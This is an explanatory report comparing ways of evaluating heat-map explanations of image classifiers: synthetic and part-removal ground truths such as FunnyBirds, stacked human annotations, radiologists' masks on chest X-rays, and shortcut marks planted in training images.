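Band matching gives the second and third maps the same score, although only the second distinguishes body from background. Correlation and squared error both give the second map partial credit. The last two maps tie in correlation, but their squared errors differ by more than a factor of two. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016), a study of maps that predict where people look, explains part of the difference. Correlation ignores any linear rescaling and treats missing and excess values symmetrically. Squared error depends on scale, so even the proportional map doesn't reach zero.

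This partial credit depends on the values the designers choose. If the body's label were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the correlation would be 0.99 for the feature-only map and 0.52 for the even one. If the label were 0.7, the correlations would be 0.57 and 0.98. A different map scores higher in each case, even though the three levels stay in the same order. The band scores in the table would not change with either label.

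A score based only on order would suit these labels better. One option is the share of pixel pairs from different levels that the heat map puts in the right order, with ties counting half. For any body label between 0 and 0.9, the weak-body map scores 1.00, the even map 0.88 and the feature-only map 0.75. The score still depends on how many pixels each level has, since half of the pairs here compare body with background.

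Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, criticise order-based tests because they can't distinguish a broad activation from a concentrated one if the pixels keep their order. They tested networks on geometric shapes over busy backgrounds and compared heat maps with the ground truth by cosine similarity, which depends on the pixels' relative values as well as their order. Their criticism is reasonable, but comparing these values is only useful if the values in the ground truth are meaningful. On the ten-pixel map, cosine similarity scores the even map higher (0.92) than the feature-only map (0.85), again because of the 0.4.

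Measuring the importance gives the numbers a meaning. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this with black-and-white silhouettes of birds. They remove one body part at a time and define its importance as

importance of a part = class score for the full image − class score without the part.

A value of 0.4 then means that the score fell by 0.4, and a different network would get a different map.

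Even so, the ranking depends on the metric. LIME, which hides segments of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, came last of six methods on overlap, with 0.29 against 0.38 for the leaders, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. It came first on a version of the area under the ROC curve, with 0.93 against their 0.56 and 0.51, and first on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a map for leaving important pixels near zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's high ROC score to its segments, which separate the bird from the background. Its low overlap suggests it was much worse at dividing importance among the parts.

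### Distinguishing from what?

A feature distinguishes a class only from particular other classes. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate the questions "why husky?", "why husky and not shih-tzu?" and the broader "why dog?". Fur texture may help answer the second question but be irrelevant to the third.

The cells raise the same difficulty. A three-tailed cell differs from a rectangle in its round outline and from a one-tailed cell in its two extra tails, while any visible part of it distinguishes it from an empty background. A single map with one set of pixels at 0.9 has to serve for all of these comparisons. The ground truth also depends on which classes the designers included. If the dataset had only one rectangular class, the corners would be enough to identify it, without the colour of its border. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that there may be no unique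 way to define the maps, and recommend that everyone involved first agree on what counts as an explanation.

For some classes, no set of pixels is a natural choice. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a dataset whose classes differ only in whether an image contains an odd or even number of triangles, and notes that it is unclear what an ordinary heat map should highlight. The one-, three- and eight-tailed cells also differ in a count, although marking all the tails is at least a reasonable convention. The plain round cell differs from the barred one in having no bar, and a map of visible features can't mark a missing feature.

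The extreme case is the class with no cell, where the ground truth is zero everywhere. No true positive is possible, so under the published formulas even a blank heat map gets zero for both precision and recall. About a tenth of the images belong to this class, so a perfect method can average at most about 0.9 over the whole test set.

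## FunnyBirds and ground truth by object part

For the artificial cells, the designers set the importance of each feature by hand. When an object has separate parts, a tester can instead measure importance by removing one part at a time, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with silhouettes of birds. *FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, presents a dataset built for this purpose. Its ground truth is one number for each part of a bird, such as the beak, for a particular network and image.

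### Flowers with marked parts

An earlier dataset, an8Flower, marks parts without measuring their importance. In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) rendered a 3D plant from 40 viewpoints, then cropped and rotated these views to produce 1,000 images per class. One version has six classes, distinguished by the colour of a single part. Another has 12 classes, with the same six colours on either the flower or the stem. A third has two classes, defined by balls on the flower or thorns on the stem. The mask covers the part that distinguishes the class, and the score is the IoU between this mask and the thresholded heat map.

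IoU again gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole mask, although a small patch of petal is enough to tell a red flower from a blue one. In the two-class version, a network could detect only thorns and predict "balls" whenever it finds none. The mask would then mark balls that the network doesn't use. Removing the balls would reveal this, because the prediction would stay the same.

### Removing a part and rendering again

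Every bird in FunnyBirds has the same neutral body plus a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. From the 2,592 possible combinations, they picked 50 at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly. Once all five parts are removed, the species can't be guessed from the body and background better than at random.

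To measure the importance of a beak, the software renders the same scene without it. Whatever was behind the beak becomes visible, so the image has no hole. The beak's importance is the resulting drop in the class score, the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability.

The heat map also has to yield one number per part. Hesse and colleagues widen each part's outline by two pixels to include its edges, then add up the relevance inside. Suppose a network gives the full bird a score of 10:

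| Part | Class score without it | Importance (drop) | Relevance on the part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beak | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Wings | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Tail | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Feet | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The heat map ranks the parts correctly except for swapping the beak and the wings, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation ρ to (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, so the map scores 0.95. A random order averages 0.5 and the reverse order scores 0. Only the order counts, so the map would still score 0.95 if it put 500 units of relevance on the wings.

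### The tests in the protocol

This comparison is one of eight measurements. Several of the others need a list of important parts, so the tester counts a part as important if it holds more than t% of the map's total relevance. If the map above has another 0.5 units on the body and background, its total is 12, and a threshold of 10% selects the beak, wings and tail. The protocol sets the threshold automatically to best balance missing relevant parts against marking irrelevant ones.

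- Accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Background independence is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.
- The controlled synthetic data check uses the sets of parts that are enough to identify each species. It takes the set that best matches the explanation and computes how much of it the explanation marks.
- The preservation check keeps only the parts marked as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same.
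- The deletion check removes the parts marked as important and counts how often the prediction changes.
- Distractibility looks at the parts and background objects whose individual removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. It is the share of these that the explanation leaves unmarked.
- Single deletion is the rank comparison described above.
- Target sensitivity uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird. If one shares its beak and tail and the other its wings and feet, the map for the first species should put more relevance on the beak and tail than the map for the second does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet.

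Completeness is the mean of the distractibility score and the average score on the synthetic data, preservation and deletion checks. Correctness is the single-deletion score, and contrastivity is the target-sensitivity score. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. An explanation that marks everything gets about 1 on the three checks and 0 on distractibility, so its completeness is about 0.5. An explanation that marks nothing also gets about 0.5, so completeness scores are only informative above that level.

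### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues ran six general methods on three networks, which accounts for 18 of the 24 combinations. Two of these methods have not yet been described in this report. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. RISE hides random areas of the image and averages the masking patterns, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image.

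| Method | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Overall: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
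| LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The other six combinations use methods made for transformers or networks designed to be explainable:

| Method or network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, which scores small patches separately and adds them up | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
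| B-cos network, trained to align its weights with the input | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN, a ResNet-50 without bias terms | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with learned examples | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients scored highest on average among the general methods, but the ranking depends on the network. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on VGG16 and 0.12 lower on ResNet-50. Differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence that one method is better, since training a network a second time changed overall scores by up to 0.039 and scores on some individual tests by more than 0.1.

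LIME's low totals come from a scoring convention. In this protocol its output is a yes-or-no map, which can't rank the parts, so it receives 0 for correctness and contrastivity. A random ranking would score about 0.5 on each. LIME's completeness, between 0.86 and 0.91, is close to that of Integrated Gradients. Attention rollout also receives 0 for contrastivity, because it produces the same map for every class.

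Hesse and colleagues identify correctness as a weakness of every method. The rescaling makes the scores look better than they are. *DECAF* (You, 2026) reproduced the RISE results and also reported the raw correlations. The scores of 0.56, 0.73 and 0.79 correspond to correlations of only 0.12, 0.45 and 0.58. By the same conversion, Input×Gradient's correlations are between 0.02 and 0.10.

### When two parts can replace each other

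Single deletion treats each part as if the network processed it independently. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not work this way, but argue that every explanation simplifies the network and that heat maps also give each feature a separate importance. Treating parts as independent fails badly when they are redundant.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if it detects a beak or a tail and 0 if it detects neither. For a bird that has both, removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, so both parts get an importance of 0, even though they are the only parts the model uses. If every part has an importance of 0, the rank correlation is undefined.

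The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this by averaging over every order of removal. If the beak is removed first, the model's output drops by 0, and removing the tail then lowers it by 1. If the tail is removed first, the two drops are swapped. Each part therefore gets (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1/2, and the two values add up to the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use the same kind of case to argue that removing one item at a time reveals little about importance.

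But the Shapley value loses information that single removal keeps. Suppose another model outputs 1 only if both the beak and the tail are present. Removing the first part now lowers the output by 1 and removing the second changes nothing, so averaging over both orders again gives each part 1/2. Single removal gives each part 1 in this model and 0 in the earlier one, so it distinguishes parts that are both necessary from parts that can replace each other. *MinShap* (2026) gives a related example from feature selection, in which three features form a chain and only the last directly affects the outcome. The first adds nothing once the last is known, but averaging over all six orders still gives it a value of 1/3, out of a total of 3. Which measure is better depends on whether the user wants to know which parts are necessary for the prediction or how to divide the credit among them.

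Parts in FunnyBirds are probably often redundant, because the 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible part combinations. If 50 combinations are drawn at random, removing one part from a bird leaves more than one species possible only about 8% of the time. In the other cases, the remaining four parts still identify the bird, and a good network should predict the same species. Its raw score for that species can still fall, so deleting one part at a time often ranks parts by score drops that don't change the prediction. DFKI notes that synthetic datasets don't always meet the ideal of a single valid reason for each label.

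The completeness tests handle redundancy better, since they accept any set of parts that identifies the species and can remove several parts together. Distractibility partly offsets this advantage. For the beak-or-tail model, an explanation that marks exactly those two parts passes the three checks. But removing any single part doesn't change the output, so distractibility counts all five parts as irrelevant and gives the explanation 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, leaving aside background objects.

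Exact Shapley values would be feasible to compute here because five parts have only 32 combinations. A tester would need 32 renderings per bird instead of the 6 that single deletion requires.

### Turning pixels into part scores

Adding up relevance within each part favours large parts. If the wings cover 400 pixels and the eyes 20, a uniform heat map puts 20 times as much relevance on the wings. If larger parts also tend to affect the network's output more, this uninformative map will score above 0.5 for correctness. Attention rollout's score is a reason to check for such effects. The method ignores the class entirely, yet its correctness of 0.76 ties with BagNet's, behind only RISE on the same transformer. Scoring a uniform map alongside the others would show how much size alone contributes.

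Averaging the relevance over each part would favour small parts instead. Summing suits Integrated Gradients because its relevance values add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. Grad-CAM's values don't add up to this difference, so there is less reason to expect their sum over a part to match the effect of removing it.

Widening the outlines enlarges small parts proportionally more, which slightly offsets the advantage of large ones. Where parts lie close together, their widened outlines can overlap, and relevance in the overlap counts towards both parts.

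Relevance that falls between the parts counts towards none of them. Hesse and colleagues never remove the body, so it has no measured importance, and single deletion ignores any relevance on it. A map with 90% of its relevance on the body could score perfectly on correctness if the remaining 10% ranked the five parts correctly. However, such a map would tend to score poorly on the completeness tests, because the total used for the threshold includes the body.

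The benchmark also can't test detail finer than a part. If a network recognises a beak by its tip, a map that marks only the base gets the same part score as one that marks the tip. But finer divisions can leave the scores of different methods too close together to compare. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), by the designers of FunnyBirds, applied single deletion to ImageNet photographs, using square patches instead of parts. With 16 patches, the best general method reached a rank correlation of about 0.25 on ResNet-50. With 64, most methods fell between 0 and 0.06.

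Converting explanations into part scores involves even more choice when they aren't heat maps. ProtoPNet explains a prediction with boxes around patches that resemble its learned examples. The original protocol gives every pixel in a box the full importance of the match, so large boxes count for more. *Tell me why* (2025), which tests another network of this type, divides each match's contribution among the locations it covers. A match worth 6 that covers three locations then adds 2 at each, for a total of 6, whereas giving each location the full value would make the total 18. In a separate analysis of 1,000 ProtoPNet patches, Hesse and colleagues found that 26.3% touched no part of the bird and 18.5% contained four or five parts, so many of these explanations have no clear part score under either rule.

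Explanations that draw on a network's deeper layers have a further problem, which is that the internal features at one part of an object may also describe other parts. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. With the vision transformer DINOv3, features taken from a bird's wings predicted attributes of its head almost as well as features taken from the head itself. High relevance at the wings in a deep layer may therefore depend on pixels elsewhere on the bird. Removing the wings from the image is a good way to detect this because it changes the input rather than the internal features.

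Aniraj and colleagues reduce the leakage by separating the parts before the network extracts its final features. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) also addresses this leakage in vision transformers, and tests its explanations by correlating the contribution attributed to each part with the effect of removing that part.

Some evidence consists of an object's attributes rather than its parts. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a synthetic dataset modelled on medical images, has ground truth for attributes such as a nodule's intensity, shape and margin. A tester can blur a nodule's sharp margin, but can't remove the margin and leave the rest of the nodule unchanged.

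### Unfamiliar images

If a network has only been trained on complete birds, removing the beak could lower its class score just because the image looks strange, even if the beak carried little information. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove between zero and five random parts from each image in half of the training set. Several species may fit the parts that remain, so they count all of those species as equally correct during training.

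This makes the test images familiar, but it also means that the results apply to networks trained for the benchmark. The 2024 study of photographs by Hesse and colleagues gives an idea of how much such training matters. They fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had one random patch blanked out. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM outscored a version of Integrated Gradients before fine-tuning, 0.34 to 0.26. Afterwards, Integrated Gradients was ahead, 0.26 to 0.24. The networks' normal accuracy hardly changed, but the probability that ResNet-50 gave the correct class changed by 0.049 on average. That is over a third of the average difference between ResNet-50 and VGG16, so the fine-tuned network is similar to the original but not interchangeable with it.

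Hesse and colleagues used square patches partly because blanking out a part along its outline can add information. A beak-shaped hole still shows the shape of the beak. Rendering the bird again without the part avoids this problem, but that isn't possible with photographs.

The importance of a part also depends on what replaces it. You's study compared the effect of removing each part with the effects of two other treatments, filling the area in from its surroundings and covering it with background texture. Across three networks, the effect of removal had an average rank correlation of only 0.32 with the effects of these treatments. DECAF, You's explanation method, which follows the effect of a removal while the image is gradually revealed, predicted them better, at 0.41. Filled-in areas can contain smudges that the FunnyBirds training images lack, so some of the disagreement probably comes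 from unfamiliar images rather than from the parts themselves. You's study also tested explanations on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined parts. Covering each part in turn correlated at 0.48 with a separate part-removal test, and exact Shapley values correlated at 0.43.

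## Human-drawn masks and the agreement of several annotators

Another way to define relevant pixels is to ask people which parts of a picture are the evidence for its class. Removing a part, such as a bird's beak, instead measures how much one network relies on it. People also draw object outlines, but those annotators only had to show where the object was. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked for the evidence and combined ten people's answers into one graded map.

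### Ten annotators per picture

The benchmark used annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who were told to circle the salient areas that explain the target object. It covers 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC (50 for each of its 20 categories) and 100 from ImageNet. Each annotator worked through 12 images, and the first two were the same for everyone to check attention.

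In the stacked mask, a pixel's value reflects how many of the ten people selected it. For animals, people tended to select the face, whereas an outline gives the face and a paw the same weight.

Mohseni and colleagues then removed everything outside the object's exact outline, which two of them had drawn. They did this to remove mouse slips, but it also deletes background that an annotator marked on purpose, such as the tracks under a train. The mask therefore can't show whether people regard the surroundings as evidence.

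### One set of drawings, four ground truths

There are several ways to merge drawings, and the choice can decide which heat map wins. Suppose an image of 100 pixels shows a dog that covers 18 of them, and three annotators mark the following parts:

| Part | Pixels | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 4 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Ears | 2 | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
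| Body | 10 | no | yes | no | 1/3 |
| Tail | 2 | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| Background | 82 | no | no | no | 0 |

The union contains every pixel that at least one person marked, which is the whole dog. The majority mask contains the 6 pixels of the face and ears, which at least two people marked. The intersection contains only the 4 pixels of the face, which all three people marked. The average keeps all the levels of agreement: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

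Now take one heat map that marks only the face and another that marks the whole dog evenly, both with the value 1. Their IoU with each ground truth (soft IoU for the average) is as follows:

| Ground truth | Face only | Whole dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Majority | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Intersection | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The whole-dog map scores higher on the union and slightly higher on the average, while the face-only map scores higher on the other two. Mohseni and colleagues use a different score, 1 minus the mean absolute difference between map and mask. Over all 100 pixels, the face-only map scores 0.95 on the average by this measure, and the whole-dog map scores 0.91. An empty map also scores 0.91, because this measure, like pixel accuracy, gives credit for blank background.

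Adding annotators shrinks the intersection of their drawings and enlarges the union. If each person marks a given face pixel with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the pixel has a 73% chance of being in the intersection of three drawings but only a 35% chance with ten. If each person mistakenly marks a given background pixel with probability 0.05, its chance of being in the union rises from 14% with three people to 40% with ten. A majority vote becomes more reliable with more annotators, as long as most of them are right about each pixel.

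A tester can compare these rules only if the dataset includes each annotator's drawing. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a collection of chest X-rays, provides separate annotations from three radiologists for each training image but only the consensus of five radiologists for each test image.

The average measures agreement between annotators, though it can look like a scale of importance. The tail's value of 1/3 means that one person in three marked it, not that it is a third as important as the face. Annotators can only include an area or leave it out, so if all three had considered the tail weak evidence but still worth including, its value would be 1. Middle values can also come from different readings of the instructions, or from unsteady hands along the edge of the ears. The average also doesn't depend on the classifier. If a network recognised the dog mainly by the fur on its body, a faithful heat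 map would be strongest on pixels with an average of 1/3.

### Comparing the masks with people's ratings

To test whether stacking helps, Mohseni and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a VGG-19 network using 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They scored these maps against the stacked masks and against plain outlines. Then 200 new participants rated how well the AI explained the object in each image on a scale from 1 to 10.

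The two sets of scores were closely related, with a correlation of 0.896, but the line relating them differed significantly from the line on which both scores are equal. Mohseni and colleagues conclude from this difference that the stacked masks contain additional information. The stacked masks clearly do, since they separate the face from the body, but the test doesn't show it, because halving every value in the outlines would also move the line without adding any information.

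The ratings are better evidence. They correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the stacked masks and at 0.268 with the scores from the outlines. The 0.268 may be a misprint, because it is also the published intercept of the regression line for the outlines, which has a slope of 0.313. In the other two comparisons, the correlation equals the slope. If it does here too, the outlines' correlation is 0.313 and the advantage of stacking is smaller than reported. The scores from the stacked masks account for only 18% of the variation in ratings.

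A perfect match with the ratings wouldn't be desirable, because the ratings have their own biases. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 out of 1 against both kinds of mask. These maps marked only one target object in pictures that contained more than one. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the ratings to inattention, but the raters may have thought that one dog was enough to justify the answer "dog".

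Raters also penalized maps more for missing parts of the object than for marking the background. The slope of the line relating error to rating was −0.306 for missed object parts and −0.121 for marked background. This may make it harder for users to spot a bad classifier, since relevance in the background is often the only visible sign of one.

The look of the map also seems to matter. Participants rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the error scores did not account for the difference. But smooth maps are not always preferred. In *SHAMSUL*, a study of chest X-rays by Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023), Grad-CAM did best on the numerical comparison with experts' outlines, but the researchers judged LIME's visualisations the most medically meaningful.

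### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

In medicine, the annotators need to be experts. The best-known expert-annotated medical benchmark is CheXlocalize, which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published in 2022 with a comparison of seven explanation methods. According to Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize* page, the dataset has 902 chest X-rays from 700 patients, with outlines for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.

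Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the ground-truth masks. According to Alam and colleagues, the radiologists outlined each finding on X-rays already labeled positive for it. The masks therefore show where the finding is, but not necessarily what convinced a radiologist that it was there. For *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022), two radiologists instead had 90 seconds per image to draw a box around the clinically relevant region. Their boxes agreed closely, but the comparison covered only ten images.

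CheXlocalize also measures how well experts agree. Three more radiologists outlined the findings on the 668 test images and marked the most representative point of each. Scoring their points against the first two radiologists' outlines, as if the points came from an explanation method, gives a human benchmark. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) describes this benchmark as a performance ceiling set by variability between readers. All the explanation methods in the original study consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

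Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) provide newer scores in *MedicalPatchNet*. Their network cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. Its basic heat map displays the 64 patch scores and so shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the decision. They compared this map with Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, both applied to a conventional network of similar accuracy. The hit rate below is the pointing-game score, in percent.

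| Finding | Radiologists | Patch map | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) | 51.0 | 48.2 | 51.6 | 40.1 |
| Lung opacity | 55.9 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| Enlarged heart | 97.2 | 26.9 | 37.6 | 24.6 |
| Collapsed lung | 100 | 79.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 81.4 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 32.5 |

The heat maps' hit rate of about 50% for consolidation looks less poor against the benchmark, because the second group of radiologists did no better. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists almost always agreed, but the heat maps usually missed. Wienholt and colleagues think the radiologists' marks and the heat maps may both be reasonable here. A radiologist points to the whole heart, while a network may need only the edges that show how wide it is.

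The patch map is an unusually clear case of a low score that doesn't indicate a wrong explanation. It misses the outline about half the time, even though its patch scores are the actual basis for the network's prediction. The misses can come from the coarse patches, from smoothing the map over shifted copies of the image, or from evidence outside the outline. The patch map's higher mean also doesn't prove that it is a better explanation method than Grad-CAM, because the two maps explain different networks. When the researchers measured overlap on correctly detected findings, the patch map scored lower, with a mean IoU of 0.16 compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM++.

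Gosai and colleagues put general-purpose AI models on the same scale. They told GPT-4, GPT-5 and the medical model MedGemma that a finding was present and asked for the square of an 8×8 grid that showed it best. Over nine findings, GPT-5 scored 49.7%, GPT-4 39.1% and a random square 11.9%, compared with 80.1% for the radiologists and 59.9% for Grad-CAM in the original study. (Grad-CAM's average over the same nine findings in Wienholt's study is only 38.7%, so the network matters a great deal.)

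On enlarged hearts, GPT-4 outscored Grad-CAM by 89.1% to 50.7%, mostly by choosing squares near the middle of the image. The centre baseline in the pointing game on photographs uses the same strategy. It works here because the heart is in the middle of the chest, but it doesn't explain any classifier's decision.

### What agreement with experts can show

Defenders of expert masks start from what users need. The usual reason for showing doctors heat maps, given by Harvard Medical School, is that doctors could see whether the AI uses the same areas as they do or irrelevant ones. A map that doctors can't relate to anatomy is of little help with this. Masks can also be reused indefinitely, while ratings may have to be collected again for every new explanation method, as Mohseni and colleagues point out. They acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure faithfulness and that they assume the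 explanations are faithful.

Defenders can add that the alternatives are not clearly better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests that replace hidden pixels with a fixed value can give distorted results. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

Critics reply that the comparison can reward the wrong heat map. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, a marker for the patient's right side, and every X-ray without a fracture carries an L. A network trained on these images learns to read the letters and ignore the bones. A faithful heat map would mark the letter and miss the fracture, so it would score worse than a method that marks bones at random and sometimes hits the fracture. The scenario is artificial,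 but they cite studies in which real networks for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied partly on such markers. In one of their own examples, a network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four kinds of heat map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition.

The argument is easiest to see with all four combinations of model and map. The scores are mass accuracy against a radiologist's outline of the fracture:

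| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good model, uses the fracture** | Marks the fracture: 1.0 | Marks the letter: 0 |
| **Bad model, uses the letter** | Marks the letter: 0 | Marks the fracture: 1.0 |

An unfaithful map of the bad model could also mark something else and score 0. A high score can come from a good model with a faithful map or a bad model with an unfaithful one, and a low score is just as ambiguous. The table does support the defenders in one respect, because the score is a fair test of the map if the model is already known to be good, or of the model if the map is already known to be faithful.

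When neither is certain, the value of a high score depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose that 60% of a method's maps are faithful and that the network uses the fracture in 70% of its decisions, independently of whether the map is faithful. Suppose also that half of the unfaithful maps for letter-based decisions highlight the fracture anyway. Then 42% of all maps are faithful hits and 6% are unfaithful hits, so a map that hits the fracture is faithful with probability 42/48, or 88%. If the network uses the fracture in only 30% of its decisions, 18% of all maps are faithful hits and 14% are unfaithful hits. A hit then slightly lowers the probability that the map is faithful, from 60% to 56%.

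Doctors can't catch a network that reads letters unless the heat map marks the letter. A developer who chose the explanation method that agreed most with radiologists could end up with one that hides the mistake. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports the CheXlocalize researchers' conclusion that doctors can't yet rely on heat maps to confirm an AI model's decision about a particular patient. The low agreement scores support caution, but high scores alone would not have shown that the maps were reliable.

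### Measuring both in 2026

Recent studies test agreement with experts and faithfulness separately. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices with radiologists' outlines. One version was also trained to make its Grad-CAM map move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The training did not use the outlines.

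The extra training goal raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and mass accuracy from 11% to 18%. Three faithfulness tests showed no consistent gain. The score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on the test that restores pixels in order of importance, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 on the one that deletes them (lower is better), and stayed at 0.57 on the third. These changes are small next to the variation between the five groups of patients, so faithfulness probably hardly changed. The training also altered the network itself, which may now rely more on the tumour. Comparing the maps with the masks can't show whether it does or whether only the maps' appearance changed.

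For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94% of the time, but only 3% to 5% of the relevance lay on the tumour. Akter and colleagues leave open whether Grad-CAM was wrong or the network used something other than the tumour. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other cues, including anatomy and the choice of slice.

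Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. On CheXlocalize, no heat map from these models had a mass accuracy above 0.22. Their positive control, Grad-CAM on an ordinary chest X-ray classifier, scored only 0.21, so the low figure alone is not strong evidence against the vision-language models.

In their other, more informative test, they covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and measured how much the model's answer shifted. For MedGemma, patches with higher attention tended to be slightly less important, with a rank correlation of −0.10. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so there was hardly any visual evidence for a heat map to show.

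Sadanandan and Behzadan call a heat map faithful only if it also overlaps the radiologists' annotations better than control regions do. This extra condition makes plausibility part of the test for faithfulness, and a correct map of a network that relies on letters in the image would fail it. In their measurements on a second set of X-rays with radiologists' boxes, MedGemma's attention had a mass accuracy of 0.09, and the map of the patches that changed its answers had 0.15. A heat map that reproduced those effects perfectly would therefore put 85% of its relevance outside the boxes.

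## Marks planted in the training data

If a network diagnoses fractures from a letter in the corner of an X-ray, a correct heat map highlights the letter. Researchers can test explanations by planting this kind of shortcut themselves. They add a watermark, patch or box to training images so that it predicts the label, train a network on them, and use the mark's pixels as the ground-truth mask. They don't have to guess which pixels are the evidence, but they do have to show that the network uses the mark and nothing else.

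### Labels that only the mark can predict

A network can ignore the mark if the rest of the picture is enough to predict the label. To prevent this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues first weaken the link between picture and label (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). Using photographs of two bird species, they keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. They then add the mark to every image whose new label is positive.

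A classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.7 the limit is 70%. At r = 0.5 the new label is a coin toss, so knowing the species doesn't help. Any network that reliably exceeds the limit must be using the mark. Luck is unlikely to explain a high score, because each pair of species has 200 test images, and the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly at r = 0.5 is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

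Zhou and colleagues define the mask as the union of the areas that the manipulation could change in either class. Suppose positive images had a watermark at the top and negative images had one at the bottom. A network could use only the top area and classify an image as negative when that area has no watermark. If the mask for a negative image covered only the bottom watermark, relevance at the top would count as an error even though the network used that area.

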